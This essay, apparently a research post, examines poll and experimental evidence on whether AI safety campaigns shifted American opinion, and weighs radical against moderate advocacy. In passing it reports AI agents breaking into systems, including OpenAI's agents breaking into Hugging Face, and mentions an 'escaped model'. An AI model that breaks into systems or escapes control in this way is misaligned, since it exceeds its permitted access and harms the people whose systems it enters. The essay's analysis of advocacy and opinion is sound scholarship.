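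The pause letter may have created some of this support within weeks. But 72 percent of adults told Rethink Priorities that they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, so few can have been following the debate closely. Many probably learned about the letter from the poll question, which mentioned it. They seem to have favored caution without much persuasion.

Support for an immediate pause was 64 percent in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 13 points higher than in 2023, but the questions were too different for this to be evidence of a gain. The 2023 question described a disagreement among technology leaders, and the 2025 question asked about a different kind of pause, one that would last until developers proved AI safe.

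### Campaign dates and poll dates

The most prominent campaigns came in 2023 and from the fall of 2025 onward. Two months after the pause letter, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. PauseAI, a protest movement, also began demonstrating in 2023.

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A month later, the Future of Life Institute organized a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. A documentary, *The AI Doc*, followed in 2026.

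| Campaign | Last result before | First result after |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | 38% more concerned than excited (Pew, Dec. 2022) | 52% (Pew, summer 2023) |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | 46% concerned about extinction (YouGov, Apr. 2023) | 43% (YouGov, Nov. 2023) |
| Book and superintelligence statement, fall 2025 | 50% more concerned than excited (Pew, June 2025) | 52% (Pew, June 2026) |

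Only the pause letter coincided with a large rise in concern, but ChatGPT was spreading at the same time. OpenAI had released it two weeks before Pew's December survey. Millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time in those months, and the news carried many stories about cheating students and threatened jobs. After the extinction statement, concern was 3 points lower on YouGov's question about extinction, where the statement should have had its clearest effect.

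*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that expert statements, government action and polls all show a rise in the perceived cost of uncontrolled AI. One of the polls it cites is a 2023 YouGov survey in which 43 percent of respondents were concerned about extinction. A single figure can't show a rise, and in YouGov's own series this one was part of a decline.

The AI industry has also tried to change public opinion. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI Try to Ease Public Anxiety* (2026), OpenAI published policy ideas in April 2026 to address worries about jobs and inequality, including a four-day workweek and a public fund that would pay people a share of AI profits. Two months later, Pew found no sign that public opinion had warmed. The industry's super PACs spent far more, but their ads mostly avoided the subject of AI.

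### Other reasons to worry

Fear of job losses fits the recent trend best. The share of adults who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026. In Gallup's polling, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who expected AI to reduce jobs over the next 10 years rose from 62 to 75 percent in one year. That age group's opinion of AI also soured the most. The connection could run in the other direction, since people who already dislike AI may be quicker to expect job losses from it.

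Personal experience doesn't seem to reassure people. In Gallup's survey, 70 percent considered themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64 percent in 2024. The Next Web (2026) reports that 21 percent of workers used AI in their jobs, up from 16 percent in 2024, and that many more workers were worried than hopeful about where it was leading. In YouGov's late-2024 survey, 49 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36 percent of all respondents. Some of them may have learned about the risk from campaigners.

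In March 2026, a slight majority of respondents told Quinnipiac University (2026) that AI was developing faster than they had expected.

Some public concerns about AI have little to do with frontier models. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a poll in which higher electricity costs were the biggest concern for 29 percent, blackouts for 24 percent and job losses for 21 percent. Reports of suicides linked to chatbots visibly increased curiosity about regulation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and Britain's 2023 summit, and rose only in late August 2025, when the press covered the suicides. Searches measure curiosity rather than support, but advocates had been trying to attract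 that curiosity for more than two years.

It is too early to say much about how the AI agents' break-ins of 2026 or the executives' September call for a slowdown affected public opinion, because Pew's latest survey came before both. The nearest comparison is YouGov's question about the pace of AI. Between June and October, the share who said "too quickly" rose overall but fell among Republicans, whose president had rejected a slowdown during that period. YouGov also changed whom it surveyed, so the two results may not be directly comparable.

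### Why timing can't settle it

Suppose that half the people in a survey support a slowdown. An advocacy group shows a video to a random half of them and nothing to the rest. A month later, support is 54 percent among those who saw the video and 52 percent among those who didn't. The video's effect is

(54 − 50) − (52 − 50) = 2 points.

The other 2 points came from something that reached both groups, such as a news story about an escaped model. If the advocates had surveyed only the people who saw the video, they would have attributed the whole 4-point change to the video.

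Even this experiment would need a large sample. With n people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between two shares near 50 percent is about

1.96 × √(0.5 / n).

Measuring a difference between two groups with a margin of error of 2 points takes about 4,800 people per group. Two national polls of 1,000 people each, one before a campaign and one after, have a margin of error of more than 4 points for the change, so they would usually miss a 2-point shift.

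A national campaign leaves no comparison group, because anyone may have heard about the pause letter. Campaigners could create one by running advertisements in randomly chosen cities and surveying people in those cities and in others. Without such a test, the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers decide which messages each participant reads.

### Experiments with warnings

The largest of these studies, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), tested news headlines in three experiments in 2024. Most of the 10,800 participants were American and the rest were British. Depending on their group, they saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw none.

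In two experiments, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. That is about the average change if one reader in four moved up one step and nobody else moved. On a ten-point scale, the effect was 0.31 points, and it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

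Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this. Participants in every group still considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

People can believe that a catastrophe is possible and still oppose a pause, so experiments that ask about policy are more useful here. In a randomized experiment with 1,200 Americans, participants read a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The frightening article raised the share who rated the risk as extremely high from 2 to 9 percent and increased support for a six-month pause the most. All three articles increased support for an AI agency like the Food and Drug Administration. The hopeful article increased it at least as much as the others, apparently because its readers were more confident that regulation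 would work.

Warnings about harms short of catastrophe can also make people want drastic measures. In randomized studies reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections were significantly more likely to support a complete stop to AI development and use. Among people who had not read about deception, 39 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats already supported a stop. A faked video of a candidate is a poor reason to halt medical AI, so many respondents were probably expressing general disapproval. Advocates should be careful about treating such answers as support for an actual halt.

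A frightening text can also have effects that safety advocates don't want. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 people excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterward the readers viewed AI's effect on society less favorably and were less confident that testing could make AI systems safe. The results on testing were about 37 times as likely if confidence had changed as if it had not. Mandatory testing is one of the most popular AI policies, so its advocates might do better to explain how a test could catch a dangerous model than to describe only the danger.

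The same readers did not clearly change their view of how likely people were to lose control of AI, the fear closest to what they had just read. Hou and colleagues compared each group's answers before and after reading, but for this text they had no control group that read something neutral. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly.

The largest reported change in beliefs comes from an even less typical setting, a Harvard book talk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 percent before the talk to 70 percent afterward. The people least familiar with the subject changed their estimates most. But the audience's initial estimate was hardly typical of the country, and attendance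 was not randomly assigned.

### Counter-arguments and fading

In real campaigns people also hear counter-arguments, and an informal series of online polls with about 570 Americans suggests that these can make advocacy less persuasive. Participants estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or severely disempower humanity, read an argument for worrying, and estimated it again. In the first round, counter-arguments appeared below each argument, and 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. In the main round, without counter-arguments, 20 percent raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them and 65 percent did not change them. The average estimate in that round rose by only 1.3 percentage points.

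The argument that experts are worried was the least effective, possibly because it included an expert estimate of about 5 percent, which was lower than many participants' own estimates.

None of these experiments shows whether the effects last, and research on other political messages gives reason to doubt that they do. During the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomized when and where a candidate's television ads ran. The ads had a strong effect on voters' preferences, but most of it disappeared within a week or two. Opinions about AI might be easier to change permanently because people have thought about it less than about political parties, but for the same reason, the next message could change them back.

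### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should talk less about extinction because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. To test this, in October 2025 they showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages and asked which message in each set was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last.

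This method ranks messages against each other but doesn't measure whether any of them changes people's minds. Messages about jobs could have finished first, and those about extinction last, whether or not either persuaded anyone. People are also poor judges of what would make them sign a petition. In focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to them as a political issue, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

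Focus groups by the research firm Engagious suggest that a real incident can make catastrophic risk easier to believe. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which conservatives and liberals recorded their reactions while listening to a script. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and conservatives took the danger much more seriously.

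Engagious also changed other parts of the script, and focus groups are small, so the story may not explain the whole effect. But most participants had not heard of the break-in before the session, and an incident can't change people's opinions until someone tells them about it. Events and advocacy are therefore partly joint causes, and it may not be possible to separate how much each contributed.

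The July groups also supported all six safety policies in the script, including government testing and a way to shut AI systems down, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So a campaign for those policies may not need to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction. Participants in the same sessions did not believe many of the industry's promises about longer lives, cheaper food and economic growth.

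### Worry without priority

Advocates have had less success in making AI an issue that people vote on. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6 percent put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Twenty-five percent of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

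That leaves about 2 percent who did both. So only about 7 percent of the people who expect extinction (2 of 27 points) treat AI as a top issue, hardly more than the 6 percent of all voters who do. If that pattern holds, a campaign could persuade millions more people that AI threatens humanity and still gain few votes for a safety bill. Some of the people who expect extinction may have been thinking of the distant future, or may doubt that any politician can do much about it.

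AI has become more important to voters, though from a low level. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked it 29th of 39 issues but found that it had risen more than any other in a year. In Chapman University's yearly survey of fears, Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or of not having enough money for the future, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Two weeks after the survey came out, Americans voted mostly on other issues, so how much people fear something is weak evidence of how they will vote.

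### What politicians will say in public

Holly Elmore, who founded the protest group PauseAI US, thinks the campaign for a pause has already changed politics. AI safety experts in Berkeley told her in 2023 that a pause was almost impossible and that extinction was too "weird" a subject for a mass movement. She argues in *Overton window shift amnesia* that people judge what is reasonable by the culture around them, then forget that they ever thought differently. She remembers that most adults around her did not support gay marriage in 2000, and that many of them later believed they had always supported it.

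Elmore doesn't claim that campaigners created public support for a pause. She says she began asking the experts about it because the idea had polled so well after the 2023 letter. Her claim concerns salience and what officials will say and do, and she gives several examples:

- Mitt Romney, the former senator and presidential candidate, called extinction risk from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority".
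- David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, shared a passage arguing that AI development should stop at once if company leaders' worst warnings are true.
- The White House used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable model, which Elmore considers a partial pause.

These changes are striking, but they don't show that the demand for a pause caused any of them. Romney had written an AI safety bill before he left the Senate, and he no longer faces reelection. Sacks may have been mocking the companies rather than agreeing with them, since he later accused Amodei of exaggerating danger to gain control of the market. Export controls are a national-security tool, and a government can restrict one powerful model without accepting any argument for slowing the whole field.

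The proposals of sitting politicians are better evidence. In 2026 a Senate candidate proposed a ban on superintelligence, the House Democratic leader called for slower AI development, and members of both parties introduced bills to let the government block dangerous models. Few politicians would have risked such proposals in 2023. But when Representative Don Beyer explained his hurry to regulate AI, he cited recent incidents and experts' warnings. Protesters may have helped make those warnings respectable, and interviews with legislators and their staff could show whether they did.

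### Radical and moderate demands

Elmore's critics worry that extreme demands discredit everyone who works on AI safety. They usually cite a March 2023 article in *Time* in which Yudkowsky argued that governments should be willing to enforce a ban by destroying a rogue data center in an airstrike. A congressional aide who remembers that article may be less willing to read a proposal for safety tests. Radical demands may also give opponents a reason to organize before advocates have won anything.

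Supporters of a mass movement reply that moderation has not protected advocates from opposition. SB 1047 would not have banned or paused anything, but leading developers still fought it until the governor vetoed it. Supporters also think that a loud demand for a pause makes testing and audits look like a reasonable compromise, which social scientists call a radical flank effect.

Most of the evidence comes from climate protests. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the motorway around London. Support rose for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. There were also signs of polarization. The survey had no comparison group, so other news that week could explain some of the change.

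Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments in which extreme protests reduced support for the protesters. In one, extreme protests also made people more concerned about climate change and more willing to act than moderate protests did. A radical group may therefore help its cause while harming its own reputation. However, studies of some other movements have found that extreme protest erodes support for the movement, and researchers can't yet predict when a radical group will help its cause despite the harm to its reputation.

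The effect may be weaker for AI. Social Change Lab suggests it works best in large movements, where people can easily tell radicals from moderates. Most Americans have probably never heard of PauseAI or the groups that lobby for audits. If they confuse the two, the moderates will share the blame for what the radicals do.

Polarization is more dangerous than mild public dislike, because a safety law needs Republican votes in the Senate and perhaps Trump's signature. Radical protest doesn't seem to have widened the gap between the parties in the fall of 2026. The gap grew around the time company executives asked for slower progress, but explicitly not a pause, and the president refused. Moderate demands can therefore also divide voters once a party leader takes a side.

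The climate experiments also surveyed ordinary people, while the dispute over AI is largely about a few hundred legislators and their aides. Researchers could show some aides a news story about a proposed pause, show others an unrelated story, and ask both groups how reasonable they find mandatory testing. If the first group found it more reasonable, that would give Elmore's side evidence it doesn't have now.
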